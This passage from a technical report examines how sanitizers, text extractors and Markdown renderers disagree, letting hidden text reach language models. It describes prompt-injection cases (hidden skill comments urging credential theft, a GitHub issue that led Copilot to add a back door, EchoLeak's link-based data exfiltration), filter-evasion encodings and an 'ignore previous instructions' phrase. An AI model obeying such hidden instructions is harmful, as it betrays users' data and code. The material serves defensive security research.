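| `<math><style><p>The kettle is green.</p></style></math>` | The kettle is green. | PHP's older parser: nothing |

In the first row, the comment has no closing `-->`. A parser that follows the standard closes it at the end of the file, so everything after `<!--` disappears. The tag stripper finds no `>` to complete its pattern and leaves the line unchanged. This could happen without an attacker if a pipeline cuts long pages to a fixed length after sanitizing them, because the cut may fall inside an ordinary comment and remove its closing `-->`.

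The tag name in the second row is invalid because HTML tag names must begin with a letter, so the parser treats `<42` as text. If a slash followed the `<`, as in `</42 The kettle is green.>`, the parser would treat everything up to the `>` as a comment.

The `iframe` and `textarea` rows work the same way. A parser that follows the standard treats the `<!--` as text and ends the element at the first closing tag, which leaves the marker sentence outside. A parser that recognizes a comment there continues to the `-->`, so the sentence becomes part of the comment. In the last row, `style` is inside a formula, so a current parser treats its contents as markup, and the `<p>` tag closes the formula and starts an ordinary paragraph. An older parser treats the contents, including the `<p>` tag, as a stylesheet.

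The danger depends on which program runs first. An unclosed comment can get past an accurate sanitizer if a crude tag stripper then extracts the text. In the other five rows, the sanitizer fails because it misses the marker sentence, which an extractor that follows the standard then outputs. Replacing an old extractor with a more accurate one could therefore make a pipeline less safe if the sanitizer stays the same.

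Sanitizers can also fail after parsing raw text correctly. OSV's *CVE-2022-23499* describes a flaw in TYPO3's sanitizer, whose parser returned the contents of elements such as `iframe` and `style` as text, which the sanitizer then left unprocessed. The flaw affected only sites that had specifically allowed one of these elements, and versions 1.5.0 and 2.1.1 fixed it. With an older Python extractor, the effect would be similar to the `noscript` example, since the extractor would find paragraphs in what the sanitizer had treated as plain text.

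### PHP's HTML parser

PHP, a programming language many websites use, has long included an HTML parser based on the library libxml2. The library officially supports only HTML 4, the version before the current standard, HTML5. This parser caused all the PHP sanitizer bypasses that Sonar reported. The bypasses relied on comments, `textarea`, `style` and `math`, which are either new in HTML5 or parsed differently in it.

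HTML 4 ends a comment only at `-->`, while HTML5 also ends one at `--!>` and treats `<!-->` as a complete, empty comment. A PHP sanitizer that follows the HTML 4 rules and allows comments could therefore misjudge where a comment ends, even if its rules for elements and attributes are carefully written.

Sonar reported the problem to PHP's maintainers on September 19, 2023. Two weeks later, the maintainers added a warning to the documentation against using the parser for sanitizing. PHP 8.4 introduced a separate HTML5 parser based on a library called Lexbor, but existing programs keep using the old one until somebody changes their code. A newer parser may also have faults. Sonar found parsing differences in a third-party HTML5 parser for PHP that attackers could use to bypass a sanitizer built on it.

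The warning is about sanitizing, but PHP developers can use the same parser to extract text. If a pipeline sanitized pages with a current parser and then extracted the text with the old one, the same disagreements would occur in reverse. For example, the old parser could omit a sentence that the sanitizer had parsed as ordinary text. Such an omission can change the meaning of the remaining text, as the missing "not" did in the earlier kettle example.

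### Loofah and a PDF generator

In the attack on the Ruby sanitizer Loofah that tehryanx described, the second program was a PDF generator, not the visitor's browser. The target was a web application that let users write reports and download them as PDF files. Loofah cleaned the users' HTML on the server, and the generator then parsed the result and laid out the pages. The application allowed comments but not `iframe` elements, whose addresses the generator would have loaded.

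To look for a disagreement, tehryanx generated 65,536 comments. Each contained an `iframe` and began with a different character. If the generator treated one of the comments as markup, it would request an address that identified the character. It made a request for number 62, the `>` sign. With the marker sentence in place of the `iframe`, the successful input was:

```html
<!--> The kettle is green. -->
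```

Loofah's parser, libxml2, treated the whole line as a comment. The PDF generator and the main browsers followed the current standard and ended the comment at the first `>`. Because the generator ran on the company's server, tehryanx could use this difference to make it fetch the server's cloud credentials and eventually run code there.

The PDF generator in this attack occupies the same position in the pipeline as a text extractor, although the attack needed an element that the generator would load. An extractor that followed the standard would have output the marker sentence from the same string.

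libxml2's developers have fixed the comment rule, but tehryanx kept finding the flaw in software that used older versions or had been written for older standards. When tehryanx described the attack, Beautiful Soup also followed the old rule if it used Python's built-in parser. If the application had passed Loofah's output to Beautiful Soup, both programs would have treated the sentence as part of a comment, and an extractor that discards comments would have removed it. With an updated libxml2, Loofah would have parsed `<!-->` as an empty comment and written it as `<!---->`, followed by the sentence as ordinary text. Beautiful Soup would have ended the comment in the same place even under the old rule, so the two programs would still have agreed, but the extractor would have output the sentence.

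## Markdown as a second markup language in the pipeline

Many extractors output Markdown instead of plain text, and people also write Markdown directly in GitHub issues, software documentation and instruction files for AI agents. A renderer parses this Markdown and converts it to HTML for human readers, but language models usually receive the unrendered source.

The difference between Markdown source and the rendered page matters when someone relies on the page to check what a model will read. For example, a maintainer may review a GitHub issue before assigning it to a coding assistant. If the renderer hides a sentence, the maintainer approves the issue without seeing everything the model receives. This is a rendering difference, but a parser differential can also occur if a filter parses the Markdown into a different structure than the renderer does.

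### Dialects and raw HTML

Markdown has several dialects. John Gruber released the original in 2004 with an informal description that left many cases open, and other developers settled them differently. CommonMark, a later specification, defines the syntax in detail, and GitHub's dialect adds features such as tables. Two dialects may disagree about whether a sentence is visible at all:

```
Tea and cake

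[^1]: The kettle is green.
```

A renderer that supports footnotes treats the last line as the text of footnote 1. Nothing on the page refers to that footnote, so the renderer may leave it out. CommonMark has no footnotes, so a renderer that follows it displays the line as an ordinary paragraph.

Markdown also allows raw HTML. In CommonMark, a block that starts with a `<div>` tag continues to the next blank line, and the renderer copies it without processing any Markdown inside:

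```
<div>
*Tea*
</div>

<div>

*Cake*

</div>
```

The first block displays "Tea" between two asterisks, and the second displays "Cake" in italics. A blank line between HTML tags usually has no effect in a browser, but here it determines which of the two languages the renderer applies.

Because of this rule, an author can use most of HTML's ways of hiding text inside a Markdown file, including comments and `hidden` attributes. Websites commonly sanitize the rendered HTML before displaying it, which protects visitors' browsers but not a model that reads the Markdown source.

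### Text that disappears when Markdown is rendered

Markdown's own syntax adds more hiding places. Each line below contains the marker sentence, and a person looking at the rendered page would normally see it in none of them:

```
<!-- The kettle is green. -->

[kettle]: /tea "The kettle is green."

[Menu](/menu "The kettle is green.")

![The kettle is green.](cup.jpg)
```

The first is an HTML comment, which most renderers copy into the page but browsers do not display. The second is a link reference definition. It assigns an address and an optional title to the label "kettle", so links elsewhere in the document can use the label instead of the address. If no link uses the label, the renderer produces no HTML for the definition.

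The third line is an ordinary link with a title, which becomes a `title` attribute in HTML. Browsers show the title only when the pointer rests on the link. The last line is an image, and the text in square brackets becomes its alternative text. When Guo and Wei put instructions in alternative text, models followed them for 27.8% of questions without sanitizing and 11.1% with sanitizing.

An HTML sanitizer could run on the Markdown source before rendering or on the HTML afterward. The results below follow from the syntax:

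| Construct | Sanitizer before rendering | Sanitizer after rendering |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Finds a comment | Finds a comment, unless the renderer dropped it |
| Unused link definition | Finds ordinary text | Finds nothing |
| Link title | Finds ordinary text | Finds a `title` attribute |
| Image alternative text | Finds ordinary text | Finds an `alt` attribute |

If the sanitizer runs after rendering, it can recognize and delete three of the four sentences, but only from the HTML. A model that receives the Markdown source still gets all four. If the sanitizer runs before rendering, its output can go to the model, but an HTML parser recognizes only the comment and treats everything else as text.

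Running an HTML sanitizer on Markdown also damages harmless content. Markdown authors can write a link as `<https://example.com>`, which an HTML parser treats as an unknown tag, so a sanitizer with an allowlist deletes it. The same happens to `<int>` in a code sample such as `List<int>`. Developers can tell the sanitizer to skip code, but then it needs a Markdown parser to find exactly the same code as the renderer does.

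A filter built on a Markdown parser could identify all four constructs, though unused link definitions need care. Some parsers look up each link's address while building the tree, then discard the definitions. A filter that used such a tree to decide what to cut from the original string would leave unused definitions in place, whereas one that wrote new Markdown from the tree would remove them.

### When conversion creates a comment

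When the source is a web page, the pipeline has to convert HTML to Markdown, and a sanitizer can run on either side of the converter. Take a page that displays an HTML comment as literal text, as a programming tutorial might:

```html
<p>Tea and cake</p>
<p>&lt;!-- The kettle is green. --&gt;</p>
```

A visitor sees the comment's punctuation and the sentence inside it. The sanitizer runs first and finds two paragraphs of text, so it has no comment to delete. The converter then decodes the character references. If it doesn't escape its output, it writes this Markdown:

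```
Tea and cake

<!-- The kettle is green. -->
```

The text on the last line is now a real comment. A reviewer whose screen renders the Markdown sees only "Tea and cake", but the model receives both lines. The commented text was visible on the original page, and the conversion hid it from the reviewer.

If the sanitizer ran after the converter, it would find the comment and delete it. It would still miss a definition created in the same way. Suppose the page displays this paragraph:

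```html
<p>[kettle]: /tea "The kettle is green."</p>
```

An HTML parser treats this line as ordinary text both before and after conversion, but a Markdown parser would parse the converted line as a link definition, which does not appear when rendered.

A sanitizer that runs after conversion also has less evidence to work with, because the converter may discard the `hidden` attributes and styles that distinguish concealed text from the rest of the page. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes the same problem with PDF files, where extraction can discard a text's position, font and rendering mode. In the paper's test, PromptGuard, a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, missed many of the hidden instructions when it received only the extracted text.

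A converter can prevent the comment problem by escaping the opening bracket. Either of these lines displays the comment as literal text in a CommonMark renderer:

```
\<!-- The kettle is green. -->
&lt;!-- The kettle is green. --&gt;
```

A backslash before the first square bracket has the same effect on the definition. The model still receives the sentence, but the reviewer can now see it too.

The converter's escaping has to suit the renderer's Markdown dialect. CommonMark lets a backslash escape any ASCII punctuation mark, but Gruber's original list does not include `<`. An older renderer could therefore display the backslash and still treat what follows as a comment. A character reference is safer in ordinary text because HTML defines it. If a later step, such as a script that makes the text easier to read, decodes the references or removes the backslashes, the renderer will treat the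 text as a comment.

Code samples need a different method because neither kind of escape works inside a Markdown code block. A converter usually puts a fence, a line of three backticks, above and below the code. If the code contains such a line, the block ends there and the renderer processes the rest as Markdown, including any comments. Converters can avoid this by making the fence longer than any run of backticks in the sample.

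### Comments in skill files

Some Markdown files are written mainly for models. A skill is a folder of instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as formatting code. Its main file, `SKILL.md`, contains a short description followed by the instructions. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the description of every installed skill enters the prompt before the user asks for anything. The instructions follow only if the agent activates the skill.

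Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, tested a skill whose body ended with an HTML comment. A reviewer who saw the rendered page would have seen an ordinary code-formatting guide. The comment contained instructions for the model to list the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, read credential files and send data to an outside address.

The researchers gave the skill to two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, and asked each to format some code. An attack counted as successful if the model's output included a call to any of the three tools suggested in the comment, even though no tool ran. Both models produced such calls. Neither did so with a clean version of the skill, or when the prompt included a warning to treat skills as untrusted, avoid sensitive actions and report hidden instructions.

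The experiment confirms that text in a comment can reach a model and change its plans, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Wang and colleagues used one task and reported a single yes or no for each model in each condition. They didn't test the same instructions as visible text, so the results don't show whether hiding them made the models more or less likely to comply. In the protected condition, the researchers combined the warning with software that blocks sensitive actions. That software acts only after a model proposes a call, so the warning was probably responsible for the change.

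The pipeline had no sanitizer, so this was a rendering difference, not a parser differential. Filtering out suspicious instructions would be difficult because a skill consists of instructions, as *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) explains. A filter that removes comments avoids this difficulty because it does not have to judge their content. Wang and colleagues recommend either removing hidden content before it reaches the model or showing reviewers the same text the model receives.

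### The GitHub Copilot issue

GitHub's Copilot coding agent can read an issue, write code to resolve it and submit the changes as a pull request for a person to review. Anyone can file an issue on a public project. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers planted instructions in one. They built a small web application to attack, then filed an issue asking for Spanish and French translations. A maintainer reading the rendered page would have seen only that request.

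The researchers first considered HTML comments, but GitHub removed them before passing the issue to Copilot. Alternative text reached Copilot, but the empty image left an odd blank space on the page. They then put the instructions inside a `picture` element, which normally offers a browser several versions of an image. GitHub's interface did not display the instructions.

GitHub's filter removed the opening and closing `picture` tags but left what was between them, so the instructions reached the model. Copilot followed them and added a back door to the application. The change was in the lock file, which lists the exact versions and addresses of a project's dependencies and which programmers rarely check line by line.

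Trail of Bits does not explain how the filter parsed the issue. If the filter parsed the element correctly and its rules kept the contents, this was permitted hidden text. Many sanitizers remove an element's tags but keep its contents, which makes sense for an unfamiliar formatting tag around a visible word. If the contents were invisible, removing only the tags leaves the text in the prompt without the markup that hid it. To keep that text out, the filter would have to delete the element and its contents.

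GitHub placed the issue's title and description between XML-style tags in Copilot's prompt, but the issue could contain its own tags, which the model could not reliably distinguish from GitHub's. The researchers used this to make part of the issue look like an earlier conversation with the user. Removing invisible text would not solve this problem, since an attacker could also write such tags in visible text.

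Trail of Bits presented one successful demonstration against its own project and gave no success rate. The company's account doesn't mention a fix.

### EchoLeak and reference-style links

Chat applications commonly render a model's answer as Markdown, so filters may also check the model's output. In 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, disclosed a related flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. An attacker could email instructions to an employee, and Copilot might retrieve them later while answering an unrelated question. The instructions told the model to include a link to the attacker's server in its answer, with confidential information in the link's address.

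Microsoft had a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that it recognized inline links, which put the address in parentheses after the text, but not reference-style links, which put it in a definition elsewhere. With a harmless address, the forms look like this:

```
[Menu](https://example.com/tea)

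[Menu][m]

[Menu][]

[Menu]

[m]: https://example.com/tea
[Menu]: https://example.com/tea
```

The first line is an inline link, and the next three are reference-style links. A Markdown renderer turns each of the four into the same HTML:

```html
<a href="https://example.com/tea">Menu</a>
```

This is a parser differential in which the chat window's renderer takes the place of the text extractor. The answer was not allowed to contain outside links, but the renderer found one in the same string that the filter had missed.

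A link still required the employee to click it, but a browser tries to load an image as soon as it appears, and the filter also missed reference-style Markdown images. Microsoft's Content Security Policy limited which sites images could come from, but it permitted an address belonging to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. By sending the image request through that service, the attacker could receive the information without a click.

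The incoming email did not depend on Markdown or invisible text. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injection, but the instructions were worded as a request to the person receiving the email and never mentioned an AI. Ravia also made the email long, with sections on topics such as onboarding and employee leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot's search system split the email into passages, so different questions could match different sections.

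According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, so customers did not need to install anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. When the details became public on June 11, Willison (2025) noted that researchers had already found similar leaks through Markdown links in a dozen other products.

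Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes reference-style links and embedded images from external content. That makes the model less likely to copy a dangerous link, but a model can also write one from plain-language instructions. They recommend limiting the model's answers to a safe subset of Markdown and allowing links only to approved sites. They based their assessment on public information and did not reproduce the attack or test the defences on Copilot.

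Adding a search pattern for reference-style links would have stopped these examples, but Markdown has other ways to write a link, including raw HTML. A more reliable filter would run after the Markdown parser and check the address of every link and image in the tree it produces. All the forms look alike by then, so the filter doesn't need to recognize each one.

### What coding assistants remove

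GitHub's documentation for Copilot cloud agent, which turns issues into pull requests, says that GitHub filters hidden characters, such as an HTML comment in an issue or pull request comment, before passing text to the agent. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page, describes the same filter. GitHub also withholds from the agent any comments written by users who don't have permission to change the project. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, however, the hidden text was in the issue itself, which the maintainer had assigned to the agent.

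Anthropic publishes claude-code-action, which runs its coding assistant Claude Code on GitHub projects. The software's *Security* page gives a longer list of what it removes. The table compares the two sets of documentation:

| Content | Copilot cloud agent | claude-code-action |
|---|---|---|
| HTML comments | Removed | Removed |
| Invisible characters | Removed | Removed |
| Image alternative text | Not mentioned | Removed |
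| Hidden HTML attributes | Not mentioned | Removed |
| HTML character references | Not mentioned | Removed |
| Link titles | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Unused link definitions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The software may remove more than its documentation mentions, so a developer would have to test the last two rows before assuming the text gets through. The documented filters may also have gaps. Digital Today reported in 2026 that researchers had attacked Copilot Agent with instructions in an HTML comment, which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's description.

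A filter in one product does not necessarily protect another from the same company. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak* describes an attack on Copilot Chat, which answers questions about a project. The researcher Omer Mayraz used GitHub's invisible comments to hide instructions in a pull request's description, and Copilot Chat read them. Because Copilot Chat had the same access as the person asking, an attacker could obtain code from that person's private projects. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

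Orca Security found another attack route through Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment. Copilot automatically processed instructions hidden in an issue, which let the researchers steal an access token and take over the project. Microsoft has patched that flaw too, according to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026).

Anthropic warns that attackers may find new ways around its filter and recommends reading the raw content of outside contributions before Claude processes them. On public projects, maintainers can also list the users whose comments Claude may receive.

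## Encodings inside encodings

Text can carry several layers of encoding, and different programs in a pipeline may remove them. A check is valid only for the decoded form it examined. If a later program decodes the text again, the result may contain tags or words that the check did not cover.

### Counting the decodings

Let d be a function that removes one layer of encoding. Starting from the same string x, the checker examines the result of n decodings and the model receives the result of m:

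```
Checker:  dⁿ(x)
Model:    dᵐ(x)
```

A sentence inside k layers is plain text for the model but still encoded for the checker whenever n < k ≤ m. In this example, an attacker has escaped a hidden paragraph twice, and has also written the first letter of "kettle" as a character reference:

```
0 decodings:  &amp;lt;p hidden&amp;gt;The &amp;#107;ettle is green.&amp;lt;/p&amp;gt;
1 decoding:   &lt;p hidden&gt;The &#107;ettle is green.&lt;/p&gt;
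2 decodings:  <p hidden>The kettle is green.</p>
```

Suppose a sanitizer deletes hidden paragraphs and any text containing "kettle is green". Its parser decodes the references once as it builds the tree, but does not look for tags in the decoded text. The sanitizer therefore examines the second line and finds neither a hidden paragraph nor the phrase. The serializer then escapes the text again and returns the first line unchanged.

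The sanitizer checks the text after decoding it once. The extractor's parser also decodes once, but a cleanup script, which a developer added because some titles arrived as "Tea &amp;amp; cake", then decodes a second time, so the model receives text that has been decoded twice. Klein and Johns found that some sanitizers add a decoding themselves by decoding character references on output.

A checker can also decode more times than the extractor does. If a checker decodes `&lt;!-- The kettle is green. --&gt;` before parsing it, the checker finds a comment and ignores it, because the extractor discards comments. But the extractor parses the original string as ordinary text and outputs the sentence.

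An attacker may not know how many times a pipeline decodes its input. In *Dancer in the Dark*, Kirchner, Möller and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with scripts that people submit to a public website and that later appear in internal systems no outsider can inspect. They built seven strings that between them ran in every context of a test collection. On the 100,000 most popular websites, those strings exposed 20 flaws in 18 internal systems. An attacker targeting a language model could similarly repeat one sentence at several depths of encoding.

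Counting is enough only if every layer uses the same encoding. Steinhauser and Tůma (2019), in *DjangoChecker*, describe a web page that escapes a value for HTML and then places it in a JavaScript string. With the marker sentence, the value might be:

```
\x3cp\x3eThe kettle is green.\x3c/p\x3e
```

A string that writes angle brackets as `\x3c` and `\x3e` contains none of the five characters that the HTML escaper replaces, so it passes through unchanged. JavaScript then decodes the escapes, and the page inserts the result as markup. Steinhauser and Tůma's tool records which sanitizers an application applies to each value, and in what order, and compares them with the parsers that will process the value in the browser. It found flaws in seven of eight mature applications. Text extractors that use JSON-LD have to handle a similar layer of encoding, since JSON can write `<` as `\u003c`.

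The order of escaping matters too. *POSTER* (Mohammadi, Chu and Lipford, 2015) gives the example of a value placed in a script inside an HTML attribute. If the application escapes the value for HTML first, a quotation mark becomes a character reference, so the JavaScript escaper has no quotation mark to escape. The browser decodes the reference before it runs the script, so the quotation mark reaches the script unescaped.

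### Layers in web pages

Programs can disagree about whether a layer of encoding is present. HTML accepts some character references without the final semicolon, so a parser decodes `&ltp` to `<p` in ordinary text but leaves it unchanged in an attribute value. A simple decoder that requires the semicolon would not decode it in either place.

Web addresses use percent-encoding, which writes a byte as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. A space is `%20` and the percent sign itself is `%25`, so a second layer turns `%20` into `%2520`:

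```
0 decodings:  /tea?note=The%2520kettle%2520is%2520green.
1 decoding:   /tea?note=The%20kettle%20is%20green.
2 decodings:  /tea?note=The kettle is green.
```

HTML-to-Markdown converters usually keep link URLs, so the sentence can reach a model in any of these forms. Some decoders turn a plus sign into a space, because web forms encode spaces as plus signs, while others leave it unchanged.

A data address begins with `data:` and contains a whole file instead of the file's location. An `iframe` can load an HTML page from a data address, and that page can contain another `iframe` with its own data address. Steinhauser and Tůma point out that the nesting therefore has no fixed maximum depth. Most extractors ignore data addresses, but a headless browser at the front of the pipeline would load the pages, and an extractor that collects text from frames would output their contents.

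Data addresses often use Base64, which writes every three bytes as four characters from a set of 64. It can also appear in ordinary attributes:

```html
<p data-note="VGhlIGtldHRsZSBpcyBncmVlbi4=">Tea</p>
```

The attribute contains the marker sentence. A filter that searches for only one Base64 version of a forbidden phrase can miss it, because the phrase has three possible encodings, depending on where it starts in a three-byte group. An extractor that outputs only text would drop the attribute, but a pipeline that gives the model raw HTML would include it.

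### One page in two character sets

The character encoding, which turns bytes into characters, is beneath all these layers. Schiller's *Encoding Differentials* (Sonar, 2024) examines what happens if a browser uses a different character encoding from the one the website intended. The mismatch rarely affects markup, because most encodings use the same bytes for angle brackets and quotation marks. UTF-7 was an exception, and in 2005 attackers could exploit it on Google's "page not found" message, which had no encoding label. The HTML standard now forbids UTF-7.

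ISO-2022-JP, an older Japanese encoding that browsers must still support, causes a similar problem. It uses escape sequences to switch between character sets. The bytes `1B 28 42` switch to ASCII, in which each byte is one character, while `1B 24 42` switches to a Japanese set that uses two bytes per character. In the next example, based on one of Schiller's techniques, `[J]` stands for the switch to the Japanese set and `[A]` for the switch back to ASCII:

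```html
<img alt="[J]">Cake[A]<p title=">The kettle is green.">
```

A parser that decodes the page as UTF-8 finds an image, the word "Cake" and a paragraph with the marker sentence in its `title` attribute. A decoder for ISO-2022-JP turns the six bytes of `">Cake` into three characters, so the quotation mark that should end the `alt` attribute disappears. The attribute continues to the next quotation mark, just after `title=`. The `>` that follows completes the image tag, and the sentence becomes ordinary text:

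```
UTF-8:         Cake(B
ISO-2022-JP:   The kettle is green.">
```

The `(B` is the printable part of the second escape sequence. A serializer that follows the 2025 change to the HTML standard would escape the `>` in the `title` attribute, which would stop this particular string, but the two programs would still use different encodings.

A missing label can cause such a disagreement because each program then uses its own default or guess. When Schiller wrote, Chrome and Firefox could both detect ISO-2022-JP automatically, and a single escape sequence was usually enough to trigger detection. Conflicting labels are also a risk. If the server's header names UTF-8 but the page's own declaration names ISO-2022-JP, a browser follows the header, but an extractor reading a copy that a pipeline saved without the header may follow the declaration. The web security scanner ZAP flags mismatched labels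 and recommends naming UTF-8 in both places.

Google has since removed part of the problem by ending Chrome's automatic detection of ISO-2022-JP. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Chromestatus, 2025) cited Sonar's research and reported that Chrome detected the encoding on only about one in 50 million page loads, while Safari did not detect it at all. A Chrome reviewer checked eight affected sites and found that only two would be meaningfully harmed. Google's *Chrome 139* (2025) lists the removal among its changes for August 5. However, a page can still name ISO-2022-JP in a label, and a text extractor outside the browser may use its own detection software.

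Automatic guesses about a page's encoding can vary for reasons unrelated to the page. Until version 73, Firefox could decode the same HTML differently depending on the language of the browser's menus, according to hsivonen.fi. In Mozilla's *Auto-detect cannot detect the encoding of an old Japanese document*, a developer found that Chromium seemed to examine only the start of a file, and that its guess changed when he removed the first part. A pipeline that splits a page before decoding it could therefore get different characters from the same bytes.

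Decoders can disagree even when the encoding label is correct. t-tera (2015) reported that Internet Explorer interpreted the byte `0E` in ISO-2022-JP as a switch to Japanese characters, whereas many other decoders seemed to ignore it. A Unicode security report quoted on hsivonen.fi describes how an attacker can split a word by inserting a switch to a two-byte character set and an immediate switch back. Security software that follows the formal syntax may not recognize the word, but a more lenient decoder could drop both switches and restore it.

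### Models that decode text themselves

In an ordinary pipeline, the number of decoding steps, m, is fixed, and a developer can count them. A language model can read some encoded text without a decoder, so it may correctly interpret a sentence that reaches the prompt with one layer of encoding left. No fixed number of decodings therefore defines what the model can read.

Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, tested how well three lightweight models recover hidden messages. One model hid a message in an ordinary answer according to a rule, such as writing it in Base64 or binary. Another received the answer and the rule and tried to recover the message. The table shows how many messages each model recovered from the same texts:

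| How the text encoded the message | Texts | Claude-Haiku-4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 string | 87 | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| Hexadecimal string | 56 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| Odd and even word lengths | 158 | 1 | 19 | 157 |

In the last row, a word with an odd number of letters stands for 1 and a word with an even number stands for 0. Gemini recovered the messages even though the rule mentioned binary but not word lengths. It had written 153 of the 158 texts, which may have helped.

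A model may also guess the hidden message rather than decode it. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had decoded correctly, for example from "me" to "ne". Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four. A standard decoder would have returned the altered message every time, so a developer cannot reproduce a model's interpretation exactly by running one on the same text.

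These models were told to decode, so the results don't show how often a model would notice an encoded string in a web page, decode it unasked and obey it. The evidence on whether models obey what they decode is much weaker. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) presented a Base64 string to a model as a riddle. The model often decoded it and sometimes did more than the decoding it was asked to do. The trials were exploratory and reported no success rates, and the model had no tools to carry out actions. An experiment on web-page summaries, covered in the next section, also included Base64.

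When a model decodes text, its output can endanger the programs that receive it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a prompt with instructions to decode a Base64 string and return only the result. The decoded string was HTML containing a script, which would run in the user's browser if the application displayed the answer without escaping it. A filter that checked only the prompt for HTML tags would have found none.

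Agents with tools can decode more than a model can unaided. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models analyse malicious scripts, gives them programs that decode Base64, hexadecimal and web addresses, reverse strings and undo simple encryption with a key. Its instructions forbid guessed decodings. If an agent with similar tools reads untrusted pages, the number of decodings depends on what it decides to do during the task.

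Some pipelines use a second model as the checker, and the two models may differ in what they can decode. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) asked the base models behind two such checkers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to decode text, and recorded no successes with Base64 or hexadecimal. However, the paper considers its measurement valid for only three of the encodings it lists with Llama Guard 3 and four with WildGuard, and treats the rest as unmeasured. The lack of successes is therefore weak evidence that these checkers cannot decode Base64.

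Nobody has a good estimate of how many real pages contain encoded instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". They say this method may miss obfuscated text and call their count a lower bound. They also cite *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, as describing obfuscated instructions on live websites.

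### Decoding until nothing changes

One apparent solution is to keep decoding until the text stops changing:

```
repeat
    previous = text
    text = decode_percent(decode_references(text))
until text = previous
```

The result is a fixed point, a string that further decoding leaves unchanged. If the sanitizer checks this string and passes it on, a later program that applies the same decoders will get the same string, however many times it runs them. The loop would expose the doubly escaped paragraph. It also handles mixed layers such as `&#37;3C`, which becomes `%3C` and then `<`. Running each decoder only once, in the wrong order, could miss these layers.

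However, the loop damages legitimate text about code. A programming tutorial might contain this sentence:

```
Source:        <p>To show a tag, type &amp;lt;b&amp;gt; in your page.</p>
Visitor sees:  To show a tag, type &lt;b&gt; in your page.
After loop:    <p>To show a tag, type <b> in your page.</p>
```

The decoded advice, "To show a tag, type `<b>` in your page," is wrong because typing `<b>` would make text bold instead of showing the tag. If an extractor then parses that line as HTML, the tag disappears and the model receives "To show a tag, type in your page." Decoding would similarly damage a guide to web addresses, since "%20 stands for a space" would lose the code it explains.

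The sanitizer could decode a copy for checking and pass on the original undamaged, but it must then check every intermediate version, because text that appears in one version may be inside a comment in the next. The sanitizer might also reject a harmless tutorial that shows readers how to hide a paragraph.

The loop also needs a limit. Each decoding shortens the text, so the loop always ends, but an attacker can make it run for a very long time. Each extra layer of escaping adds only four characters to an ampersand, turning `&amp;` into `&amp;amp;`, so a one-megabyte string could contain about 250,000 layers. A simple loop would process roughly 125 billion characters to remove them all. A sanitizer that stops at the limit should reject the text, because more layers may remain.

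Base64 is harder to include because it has no reliable marker. The word "cake" is valid Base64 for the bytes `71 A9 1E`, so a loop that decoded every valid string would destroy ordinary words. A developer could decode only long strings that produce readable text, but an attacker could split a sentence into pieces too short to be decoded.

The loop also misses any encoding its developers did not include. According to *SoK* (2026), OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection groups Base64 with invisible Unicode characters, which are a separate way of hiding text, and with languages that have little training data. A model may understand an instruction in such a language even though no decoder would change it.

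An attacker can also invent an encoding and explain it on the page. In Tailor and colleagues' experiment, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 of 72 messages without instructions for extracting the hidden symbols and 57 with them. GPT-5.4-mini's recoveries rose from 16 to 30. The explanation would have to be in a form the model could already read, so a checker could look for the explanation even if it could not decode the message.

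## What experiments show when models read hidden content

A parser differential affects a language model only if the sanitizer lets malformed markup through, the extractor turns it into text that the sanitizer's parser did not find, and the model acts on that text. Klein and Johns measured the first step for scripts, and the attack on Loofah reached a second parser, in a PDF generator. Other researchers have measured how models respond to hidden text, but no one appears to have published a test of how a language model responds to malformed markup that has passed through both a sanitizer and an extractor.

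Most existing experiments use valid files, so they test permitted hidden text or rendering differences. They still provide evidence of how models respond once hidden text reaches the prompt, because the text looks the same whether it got there through a parsing error or a lenient rule.

### Pages without a sanitizer

Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, made 141 pairs of web pages, such as news articles, product listings and privacy policies. They left one page in each pair clean and hid an instruction in the other, in one of eight places chosen at random. The places were a `div` element that the browser does not display, a transparent `div`, a comment, a script, a `meta` tag, an image's alternative text, an ARIA label (which describes an element to screen readers) and a custom attribute, where the instruction was encoded in Base64.

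A headless browser loaded the pages, and two models received both the full HTML and the visible text of each, with a request for a one-paragraph summary. One of the hidden instructions asked for the summary in the voice of a pirate. The researchers then read the summaries and judged that the instruction had influenced 41 of 140 (29%) from Llama 4 Scout and 22 of 140 (16%) from Gemma 9B. Four of the methods accounted for every success:

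| Hiding method | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| `meta` tag | 17 | 6 |
| Comment | 12 | 7 |
| Transparent `div` | 10 | 9 |
| Script | 2 | 0 |
| The other four, including Base64 | 0 | 0 |

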